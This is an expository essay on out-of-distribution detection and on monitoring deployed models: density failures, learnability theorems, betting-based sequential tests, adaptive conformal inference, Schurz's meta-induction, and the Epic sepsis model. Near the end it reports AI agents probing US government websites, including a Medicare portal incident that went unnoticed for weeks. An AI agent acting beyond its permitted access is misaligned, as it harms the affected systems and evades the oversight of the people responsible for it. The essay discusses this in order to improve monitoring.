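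A better density model might not solve the problem, because density depends on how the inputs are recorded. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) makes this point in general. For example, if brightness x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If we record x² instead, the density is 5 for an image with x = 0.1 and about 0.56 for one with x = 0.9. The second image now looks less familiar than the first, although neither image has changed.

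*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a less accurate density model can be a better detector. In one example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density ranks values by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks them by how far left they are, which gives an AUC of 0.92. The best score compares an input's density under both distributions, but a detector's designers don't know the unfamiliar one.

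Researchers have found ways to fix the original failure. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.93 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with a method that compares the densities from two models. But the method's designers already knew about the house numbers, whereas hospital B needs to detect images that nobody has anticipated.

### Near misses

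House numbers look nothing like animals, but some unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. Researchers call these near out-of-distribution inputs, and they are harder to detect. The table gives results from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) for a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The figures are FPR95, the share of unfamiliar photographs that each detector missed.

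| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 60.9% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 87.4% | 59.3% | 31.9% | 39.7% |
| VNS, the paper's own method | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

A detector can also fail on one network after doing well on others. A published method called ASH had an average AUC of 0.45 on this network, which is worse than guessing.

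Other recent methods show a similar pattern. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second signal to the maximum softmax probability, which on one network lowered the share of near misses that went undetected from 81.9% to 68.8%. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), built on a model that links images with text, missed 18.2% of the texture photographs but 60.9% of the NINCO images. For smaller photographs, *DUO* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.835 on near misses, against 0.794 for the next best method.

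Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.326 for a detector in a document test. The class labelled as unfamiliar had been used both to train the network and to fit the detector. When the researchers left that class out, the AUC rose to 0.911. They found no such leak in 24 standard pairs of datasets, so this mistake probably doesn't explain the poor scores on near misses.

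Li and colleagues think the main problem is that a classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Scores based on probabilities are also unreliable because they measure doubt about the answer rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A faint pneumonia at hospital A may get a probability of 55% although the image is familiar, while an unfamiliar image may get 99%.

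Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUC was more than five points below perfect on unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, and real detectors did worse. Li and colleagues also added an "unfamiliar" class, with cups and skyscrapers as its training examples, to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

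The evidence for language models is thinner. Li and colleagues trained BART, a 2019 model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on two other collections of sentence pairs. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty had an FPR95 above 95% on one and above 92% on the other, about as good as guessing. This may not matter much for one of the collections, SNLI, because it has the same task, so a good model could answer many of its questions correctly without recognising them as new.

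For models trained on much of the web, even deciding which inputs are unfamiliar is difficult. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, calls its examples out-of-distribution because their estimated overlap in meaning with the training data is negligible and because models do worse on them. The drop in performance is weak evidence by itself, since a familiar question can also be hard.

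### What an alarm means

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is out-of-distribution, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of familiar images. This is better than any result in the table. Among 100,000 X-rays, 100 are unfamiliar and 95 of them set off an alarm, but so do 4,995 familiar ones. The share of correct alarms is

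95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. With VNS's 58% detection rate on NINCO, only about 1.1% of alarms would be correct.

Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the alarms. If an alarm only sends the image to a radiologist, the detector is useful. It reduces the share of unfamiliar images among those the model answers from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000, though radiologists have to read 5,090 extra images. But if staff have to investigate each alarm as a possible fault, they will find nothing wrong about 98% of the time and may start ignoring the alarms.

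### No detector works against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues proved that for any detector that scores inputs one at a time, there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than guessing. A score reduces an image to one number, and two different distributions of images can produce the same distribution of numbers. For example, suppose hospital A produces four images equally often, so all four have the same density. If hospital B produces only the first of these images, its distribution is very different, but a density-based detector would give its images the same score as hospital A's. Monitoring methods can detect the difference by comparing many images, but this detector scores each image alone.

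Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a method that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if the method's expected error approaches that of the best rule in a given set as the number of examples grows. The error must approach that level at a rate fixed in advance, for every allowed combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

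"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection isn't learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is allowed, because the two may overlap. Suppose both distributions always produce the same image, and a share α of incoming images is unfamiliar. Accepting the image is wrong with probability α, and rejecting it is wrong with probability 1 − α. The best choice is therefore to reject when α is 0.9 and to accept when α is 0.1. Familiar examples contain no information about α, so a method can't choose correctly in both cases, however many examples it sees.

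Even without overlap, detection isn't learnable if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. Detection is therefore harder than ordinary learning, for which a finite VC dimension is enough. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of 224 by 224 pixels, so learnability gives a hospital no practical assurance.

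The results are better when every unfamiliar image is more than a fixed distance from every possible familiar one. Under mild conditions, a detector based on the nearest training examples will then eventually succeed. Unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones may not be far enough away. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also shows that several negative results become positive if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case, but then a hospital can't work out in advance how many examples are enough.

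### Selective prediction

The limits on learnability apply to methods that see only familiar examples. Hospital B has X-rays of its own, even if nobody has diagnosed the patients, and these can help. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a method that learns from labelled cases at one place and unlabelled cases at another, and may refuse to answer. With high probability,

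share of A's cases refused + share of B's cases answered wrongly ≤ ε

This holds for any two distributions of inputs, and a related version covers test cases chosen by an attacker who knows the trained rule. The result assumes that a single rule gives the correct answers under both distributions and belongs to a set with finite VC dimension d. With n cases from each distribution, ε is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

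As a simple example, suppose a patient is ill exactly when a measurement lies in some unknown interval. In the training data, the ill patients range from 3 to 7, and the nearest healthy ones are at 1 and 9. The interval must therefore start between 1 and 3 and end between 7 and 9. If the method refuses to answer in those two gaps, it makes no errors anywhere. It will also rarely refuse to answer for patients from hospital A, since none of the training patients fell in the gaps.

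For more complicated rules, the method trains a rule h in the usual way, then looks for another rule that agrees with h on hospital A's cases but disagrees with it on many of hospital B's. It refuses the cases where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. Suppose h flags patients by the mark that hospital A's portable machine leaves on images, and another rule flags them by shadows on the lung. If the two rules agree at hospital A but disagree on many cases at hospital B, the method will refuse the disputed X-rays, even if nobody suspected the mark beforehand.

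The guarantee doesn't limit how many of hospital B's cases the method refuses. The method could refuse nearly all of them if the two hospitals' images can almost always be told apart, as they could in Zech and colleagues' data. The bound is also vacuous for large networks, as are the learning-theory bounds that count weights. If the best rule is wrong in 1% of cases at both hospitals, no method can guarantee a combined rate of refusals and errors much below √0.01, or 10%.

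### Accepting or rejecting a whole hospital

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) instead gives methods for deciding whether to use a rule at the new site at all. The methods take labelled cases from the first site and unlabelled cases from the second, and either reject or accept and output a rule. Each method has two guarantees, both of which hold with high probability. If the method accepts, the rule's error rate at the new site is at most ε, and if the two sites' inputs have the same distribution, the method accepts. The second guarantee is needed because a method that always rejected would satisfy the first.

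One version compares the average of each feature at the two sites, then the averages of products of two features, three features and so on. If the averages are close enough, it fits a polynomial to the labelled cases and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. When the averages match, two such polynomials that nearly agree at the first site must also nearly agree at the second.

Klivans and colleagues proved that this kind of learning is feasible for some simple classes of rule:

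- halfspaces, which answer yes when a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold, and intersections of several halfspaces
- decision trees
- logical formulas with few layers.

The proofs require the training inputs to follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve or independent coin tosses. Even then, the number of averages grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million for 100 features and products of up to four. For some other classes, including rules that label an input "yes" when it falls inside an arbitrary convex shape, Klivans and colleagues proved that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) cites later work that extends such certificates to neural networks, but X-rays don't follow any of the simple distributions in the 2023 proofs.

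The first guarantee also weakens when no rule in the class is perfect at both sites. Let λ be the smallest sum of the two sites' error rates that any single rule in the class can achieve. The guaranteed error rate rises by a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. λ can't be calculated from unlabelled X-rays, because it depends on the correct answers at hospital B.

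### What justifies trusting the detector?

A learned detector may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, just like the model it checks. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) asks why we should trust a generative model on such inputs if we don't trust a classifier on them, since both rely on the same kind of network. Adding a second detector to check the first wouldn't solve this, because the second would need checking too.

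This regress affects the detector's miss rate but not its false-alarm rate. Hospital A can cap the false-alarm rate by using conformal prediction to set the detector's threshold on familiar X-rays. A similar guarantee for the miss rate would need a representative sample of unfamiliar images, and the hospital doesn't know what those will look like. The detector's results on photographs of plants or textures are poor evidence of how well it will flag X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner.

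A hospital doesn't need a learned detector for changes that people can name. An ordinary program can read the file's records and refuse images from scanner models that weren't in the test data, or from patients under 18. This relies on accurate records, and it won't catch a change that nobody listed.

Recognising an unfamiliar image is also different from recognising a likely mistake. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital could detect images from the other hospital almost perfectly. If hospital B used it to filter out unfamiliar images, it would reject almost all of the hospital's images, including those the pneumonia model would have classified correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that when images come from a different hospital, people may prefer a model that still works to one that only flags them as different.

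The opposite error is more dangerous, because the correct answer can change while the inputs stay familiar. A language model may have seen the question "Who is the prime minister?" thousands of times, yet its answer can become wrong after an election. Similarly, a new disease might produce X-ray shadows that doctors had previously seen only in a harmless condition. A detector that examines only the X-rays would miss this change, and the hospital could discover it only from other evidence, such as later diagnoses.

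## What can monitoring during use guarantee?

When hospital B compares the pneumonia model's answers with patients' later diagnoses, the staff have to decide how many mistakes are too many. Suppose they accept an error rate of 5%, and the model is wrong about three of the first 20 patients. A model with a true error rate of 5% would get three or more of 20 patients wrong about 7.5% of the time, so the mistakes could be bad luck or an early sign of failure. There are theorems about how to make this decision, and some of them don't assume that future patients resemble past ones.

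### Why repeated tests mislead

The staff could use an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That figure is right if they run the test once, after a number of patients they fixed in advance. If they repeat the test as diagnoses arrive, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one is about 19%. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that someone who keeps checking this way will typically get a false alarm eventually, even if nothing has changed.

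Dividing the 5% among the checks restores the guarantee, but Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this makes the tests too cautious. Successive checks share most of their data, and a simple division ignores this overlap.

### Testing by betting

Sequential tests allow the staff to check after every patient. In one kind, the hospital starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, before each diagnosis arrives, that the model is wrong about that patient. If the model is wrong, the hospital's wealth doubles. If the model is right, its wealth shrinks by a factor of 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. When the error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is

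(0.05 × 2) + (0.95 × 0.9/0.95) = 1

The game is fair if the error rate is exactly 5%, and at any lower rate the hospital loses money on average. If the hospital becomes rich, that is evidence that the error rate is above 5%.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how strong this evidence is. Suppose the hospital stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. If the error rate is acceptable, no stopping rule can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the hospital's average wealth never rises above 1. If it reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those cases alone would push the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. So

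P(wealth ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20 = 5%

This is Ville's inequality, and it covers the monitor's entire run, however often the staff check it. The patients don't have to be independent or come from one distribution. Scanners and seasons can change, as long as the chance of an error on the next patient, given everything so far, never exceeds 5%.

The threshold of 20 is slightly stricter than it needs to be, partly because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an exact version of the inequality. Testers can use it to derive lower thresholds that keep the same false-alarm rate.

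Now suppose the error rate doubles to 10%. The logarithm of the hospital's wealth then grows on each case by an average of

(0.1 × ln 2) + (0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95)) ≈ 0.0207

Wealth of 20 corresponds to a logarithm of about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 145 labelled cases (cases with a known diagnosis) on average. The jump past 20 raises that average somewhat, but not above 179.

In this example, no test with the same false-alarm guarantee can have an average delay below 145 if it is certain to detect the change eventually. This limit comes from a theorem in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025), which assumes independent cases from one distribution.

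Checking continuously can take less data, on average, than testing once at a fixed sample size. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. A sequential test, which can stop early in favour of either answer, needed an average of about 139 tosses when the coin was biased and 138 when it was fair.

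### How long an alarm takes

The doubling bet is best only if the new error rate is 10%, and the hospital doesn't know the new rate in advance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* describes a method that sets each bet from the errors seen so far and bets nothing while the average error is below the limit. The table gives the average delay with the best possible bet for the new error rate, so real delays will be longer.

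| New error rate | Labelled cases before the alarm, at least | Errors by then | Errors beyond those expected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,020 | 181 | 30 |
| 10% | 145 | 15 | 7 |
| 20% | 21 | 4 | 3 |

The smallest rise does the most damage before the alarm because it takes the longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected detection delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

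These figures assume that the error rate was already too high when the betting began. If the model first works well for 1,000 patients, a hospital that always makes the doubling bet will typically have only about one eighteen-millionth of a unit left. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the hospital needs about 950 more labelled cases to win back its losses and reach 20. Adjusting the bets reduces this problem. Ignoring older cases also reduces it, but makes false alarms more likely.

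Another solution, which Podkopaev and Ramdas mention, is to start a new bet with each patient and raise an alarm when any bet succeeds. The delay then no longer depends on how long the model worked well. But with so many bets, one will eventually succeed by chance, so the guarantee is instead about the average wait for a false alarm. If the threshold is 10,000, that wait is at least 10,000 cases, and detecting a rise to 10% takes about 450 cases.

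Their own test checks for a rise in the error rate instead of using a fixed limit such as 5%. It calculates the highest plausible error rate on the original test data and the lowest plausible average error rate in use, and warns the staff when the second exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. Changes that don't affect the model's performance therefore shouldn't trigger a warning. In one experiment, they blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the picture. Only moving the digits consistently raised the network's error rate enough to trigger a warning, although to a person it is arguably the least serious of these changes.

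But an average since the start can hide a recent problem. If the error rate is 5% for the first 1,000 patients and 10% for the next 1,000, the average is only 7.5%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* therefore tests the current error rate instead. In its experiments, watching the running average produced too many false alarms, while the betting methods met their guarantee but took longer to respond.

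The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is safe. The hospital could reverse the bets to win money when the model is right, and reaching 20 would then be evidence of an error rate below 5%. But that conclusion extends to future patients only if the distribution stays the same. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't cover patients who haven't arrived yet.

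### Adjusting the model instead of stopping it

The hospital can also use each error to change what the model does next. In split conformal prediction, the staff choose an error target once and keep the resulting threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the setting after every case. If α is the target error rate, αₜ is the setting used for case t, and errₜ is 1 when the set of answers misses the correct one and 0 otherwise, the next setting is

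αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The step size γ controls how much each miss or success changes the setting. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by half a point, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After T cases,

average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / γT, with t = T

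The setting can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the method includes every possible answer, so it can't miss, and the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the method outputs an empty set, which always misses, and the setting falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it starts at 10%, the average error over 1,000 cases is within

(0.9 + 0.05) / (0.05 × 1,000) = 0.019

or 1.9 points, of the target. The proof uses only arithmetic, without any probabilities, so it holds for every possible sequence of patients, including one that an enemy of the hospital had chosen.

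Such a general result guarantees little about any particular patient. A program that ignored the X-rays could output both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for nine patients and an empty set for the tenth, and its error rate would be exactly 10%. The errors could also all fall in the same week. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of cases.

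The step size also involves a compromise, because large steps make the sets swing between too large and too small, while small steps weaken the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments, which guarantees only that the error rate over 1,000 cases is within 18 percentage points of the target, though in practice the method did much better. They tested the method by predicting the volatility of 12 stocks over many years. A fixed setting failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow.

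Adaptive conformal inference and testing by betting are closely related. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* shows that both accumulate the difference between the errors that occur and the errors allowed. Testing by betting uses the total to decide when to raise an alarm, while adaptive conformal inference uses it to change the size of the next prediction set.

### Learning whom to follow

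Hospital B may get predictions from several sources, such as the pneumonia model, an older model and its own radiologists. A method from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, combines these predictions, and its guarantee also holds for any sequence of patients.

Each source gives a probability of pneumonia. Its loss on a patient is the difference between that probability and the true outcome, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. Every source starts with a weight of 1. After each patient, the hospital multiplies each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how quickly the weights change. It then uses the weighted average of the sources' probabilities as its prediction for the next patient.

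Regret is the hospital's total loss minus that of the best source in hindsight. Whenever the hospital predicts badly, the total weight of the sources must fall, because the sources that misled it lose weight. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best source. This limits how much worse than the best source the hospital can do. With N sources and T patients,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which source is best, and the second comes from reacting to individual cases. The best choice of η makes them equal, and the average regret per patient is then at most √(ln N / (2T)). With ten sources and 1,000 patients, this is 0.034. If the best source has an average loss of 0.30, the hospital's average loss is at most 0.334.

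Learning theory gives a bound of the same size for choosing among a finite set of rules, but only if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The regret bound holds without that assumption because it guarantees less. It only compares the hospital with its sources on patients whose diagnoses have already arrived, so if all ten sources are bad, the hospital may be equally bad.

### Does this answer Hume?

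Gerhard Schurz bases his defence of induction on results like this, and presents it as a solution to Hume's problem. His strategy, which he calls meta-induction, is to follow methods according to their past success. He accepts that nobody can show without circularity that induction will be reliable. But he argues that a person has a reason to use a strategy if she can show that it will do nearly as well as any method available to her, whatever the world is like. Hans Reichenbach had earlier defended induction similarly, as the best bet available even if success isn't certain.

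*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) gives the argument in two steps. First, the regret bound justifies meta-induction a priori. Second, experience shows that ordinary induction has so far predicted better than rivals such as clairvoyance, so following meta-induction now means using ordinary induction. Schurz thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the reason for trusting a good record comes from mathematics rather than from earlier good records.

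Critics mostly accept the mathematics but question other parts of the argument. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg argues that the second step can justify following ordinary induction only for the next prediction, not as a general policy. Meta-induction would switch to clairvoyance if clairvoyants started to predict better, so it gives no reason today to expect that induction will still be the best method next year. In a 2024 paper, Schurz responds by trying to extend the argument to generalisations.

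The philosopher Leah Henderson (2023) goes further and finds no convincing argument that the justification transfers to ordinary induction. The regret bound supports using the weighted average, but it doesn't justify using only the source with the largest weight, since that source could fail tomorrow while the average recovered.

Another problem is that the bound above compares the hospital only with the ten sources it already has. If a better model appears next year, the hospital will have no record of its performance on earlier patients, and doing nearly as well as the original ten may no longer be impressive. Sterkenburg (2019), in a follow-up paper on the pool of strategies, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still makes sense when people invent new methods.

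These objections seem right if the aim is to show that induction will work. Schurz's first step still gives an a priori reason to keep records and give more weight to whoever has been right. But Hume asked what supports the belief that the next loaf will nourish us, and a guarantee of predicting nearly as well as the best available guesser doesn't support that belief.

### When the answers arrive late or never

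All these methods require knowing whether the model was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and other publications, notes that correct answers are often unavailable during use. Engineers then watch for changes in the inputs or in the model's predictions. Such changes, like alarms from a detector of unfamiliar inputs, are only indirect evidence of errors.

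The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas also works when diagnoses arrive late, but the hospital will see more patients before the alarm. If staff confirm one diagnosis in ten, an alarm that needs 145 labelled cases comes after about 1,450 patients. At an error rate of 10%, the model will have made errors on about 145 of them. The method needs at least some labelled data, according to MAPIE, an open-source software library that includes it.

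A few labels can go further with help from a second model. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang and colleagues have the second model guess the missing answers, then use the real ones to correct its bias. Suppose that, according to those guesses, the pneumonia model is wrong about 8% of the unlabelled patients. On a labelled sample, the guesses put the error rate at 7%, but the true figure is 10%. The corrected estimate is

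8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor one saves few labels. The paper contrasts this with methods that use no labels, which rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the monitored model's calibration.

The correction matters most when the monitor is a learned model, such as a language model that judges another model's answers. If the judge misses half of all errors, a real error rate of 10% looks like 5%. A hospital that bet on the judge's verdicts would then be making fair bets, so it would probably never get an alarm, however many patients it checked.

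The labelled patients also have to be representative of the rest, and they may not be, because doctors don't order CT scans at random. If hospital B confirmed diagnoses only for patients whom the model had flagged, it would find false alarms but never a missed pneumonia. A model that stopped flagging anyone would have no recorded errors.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a learned model from Epic, a medical-records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when independent researchers published a large test of it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

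Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time, the group a warning could help most.

The study covers a single health system, so the model may have worked better elsewhere. But a failure this large can be detected in far fewer than 38,455 stays. If a hospital had allowed the model to miss at most 20% of sepsis cases, and the true miss rate was 67%, the best bet against that limit would have reached 20 after an average of six to eight patients with sepsis. It is harder to ensure that somebody compares the alerts with the patients' outcomes and has the authority to switch the model off.

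### When predictions change the outcome

Comparing predictions with outcomes can be misleading if doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of deteriorating without treatment. Their doctors respond by giving antibiotics early, which halves the risk, so only about 30 patients deteriorate. The comparison then suggests that the model overestimates the risk by about 30 percentage points, although its predictions were right and probably helped the patients.

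The opposite mistake is also possible. If the model becomes less accurate while doctors become better at ignoring its bad advice, patients' outcomes may hardly change.

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses this problem for TREWS, a sepsis-warning system. Researchers had found that TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making doctors more likely to give antibiotics to high-risk patients. Doctors responded to its alerts more or less often depending on their earlier experience with it, so its effect on the data may change as their trust grows.

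Checking the predictions only on patients who didn't receive the extra treatment could be unfair, because doctors choose whom to treat and may not treat patients who look healthier than their scores suggest. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would make the comparison fair but might deny some of them timely care.

### Errors that cannot be undone

An alarm is useful if the hospital can stop the model before the errors add up to serious harm. If a single error can cause that harm, a limit on the error rate offers little protection. Even an alarm set to go off at the first such error would come after the patient had been hurt.

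This is a particular concern with AI agents, which act on other computer systems. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites that summer. OpenAI learned only weeks later what had happened in an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

A statistical test couldn't have shortened that delay, because no test can use evidence that hasn't reached the people running it. Better records and faster review would help, but reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can only limit further damage. Preventing an irreversible action requires checking it before it takes effect, as a gatekeeper does with a drug order.

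### What the rules require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. They must collect data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life and correct any problems they find. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if a patient has died. The regulation covers software sold for diagnosis, so it would apply to the pneumonia model.

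The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, though this part of the Act doesn't apply yet. Providers will need a monitoring plan and will have to check whether their systems continue to meet the Act's requirements during use.

A company may want to change a model in response to what monitoring reveals. In the US, significant changes to a medical device usually need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, the law has let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another review.

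For example, a plan might allow the developers of the pneumonia model to retrain it on images from new scanners if the new version catches at least 90% of pneumonias in a fresh test. The developers commit before use to how they will respond to evidence collected during use. But companies don't have to submit a plan, and a plan doesn't cover changes that nobody anticipated.

Neither the European regulation nor the US law on change plans limits how long a rise in errors may go undetected. The 15-day deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. If hospital B confirms ten diagnoses a week, it will need at least 14 weeks on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%.
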